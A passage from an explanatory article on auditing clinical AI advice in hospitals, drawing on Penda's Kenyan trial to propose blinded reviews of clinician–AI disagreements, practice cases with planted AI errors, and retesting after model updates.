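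In the same trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Because only 232 cases were outright rejections, clinicians must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those 716. An audit of complete overrides alone would have missed at least two thirds of the unjustified responses.

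### A routine for a system in service

Penda's silent mode shows that a working clinic can record advice without displaying it. A hospital could combine that with independent first answers in the following routine:

1. In a random share of cases, perhaps one in ten, save the clinician's provisional answer and the AI's answer from the facts alone before either sees the other's.
2. Record what appeared on the screen, every later change of answer, the final decision and the reason for any override.
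3. Each month, have specialists review a random sample of the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.
4. Regularly run practice cases with known answers, including some in which the AI is wrong and some in which clinicians usually are.
5. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, its prompt or the interface.

Reviewers need a record of what appeared on the screen. Early in Penda's rollout, an infant died after the AI had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen. The software didn't yet track acknowledgements or display the alerts reliably, so reviewers couldn't establish whether the clinician had ignored the alerts or never seen them, and those two problems need different fixes.

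A monthly audit can be fairly small. Suppose the hospital saves both answers in 5,000 cases and they differ in 600, or 12%. Specialists review 120 of these at random and find that the AI was right in 60, the clinician in 36 and neither in 24. Then A is about 6% of all cases (0.12 × 60/120) and H about 3.6%. If clinicians adopted the AI's answer in 24 of the 60 cases where only it was right, h is 40%, plus or minus 12 points. Six months of audits would narrow the margin to about 5 points. Two specialists should judge each case independently, with a third to settle disputes, because even trained reviewers often disagree.

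The specialists should also check a smaller sample of the agreements. An audit of disagreements will miss cases where both parties give the same wrong answer, whether independently or because the AI picked up the clinician's error from the notes. Cases where the two answers differed at first but matched by the end belong with the disagreements, since either party may have given up a right answer.

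An accurate AI may make too few mistakes in a month to show whether clinicians would catch them, so the hospital has to supply some in practice cases. These should use past or invented patients in a training system, and the hospital should never show deliberately wrong advice about someone who is receiving care. Staff should know that these exercises take place but not which cases contain errors. The hospital can measure yielding and correction automatically by giving the AI scripted objections on the same cases. In some sessions, clinicians should argue with the live system in their own words, to check whether the pair does as well as the formula predicts from the separate rates.

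Software updates are common enough to plan for. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 45% of radiology AI devices in the United States had received them. After an update, the hospital can rerun the scripted objections before any clinician sees the new version. To reliably detect a rise in the yield rate from 10% to 20%, it needs to challenge about 200 right answers from each version. It can then put the new rates into the two tests for whether a change helps the pair, using its own figures for A, H, h and f.

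If the update passes, the hospital can first run it silently and then give it to half of the clinicians, as Penda did with its alerts. The hospital should measure h and f again after a month or two, because people need time to learn that the system has changed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that the hospital decide beforehand what result would lead it to restrict the system or return to the old version. They also acknowledge that there is still little evidence that such governance processes reduce harm to patients, so the hospital should track patients' outcomes as well as the four errors.
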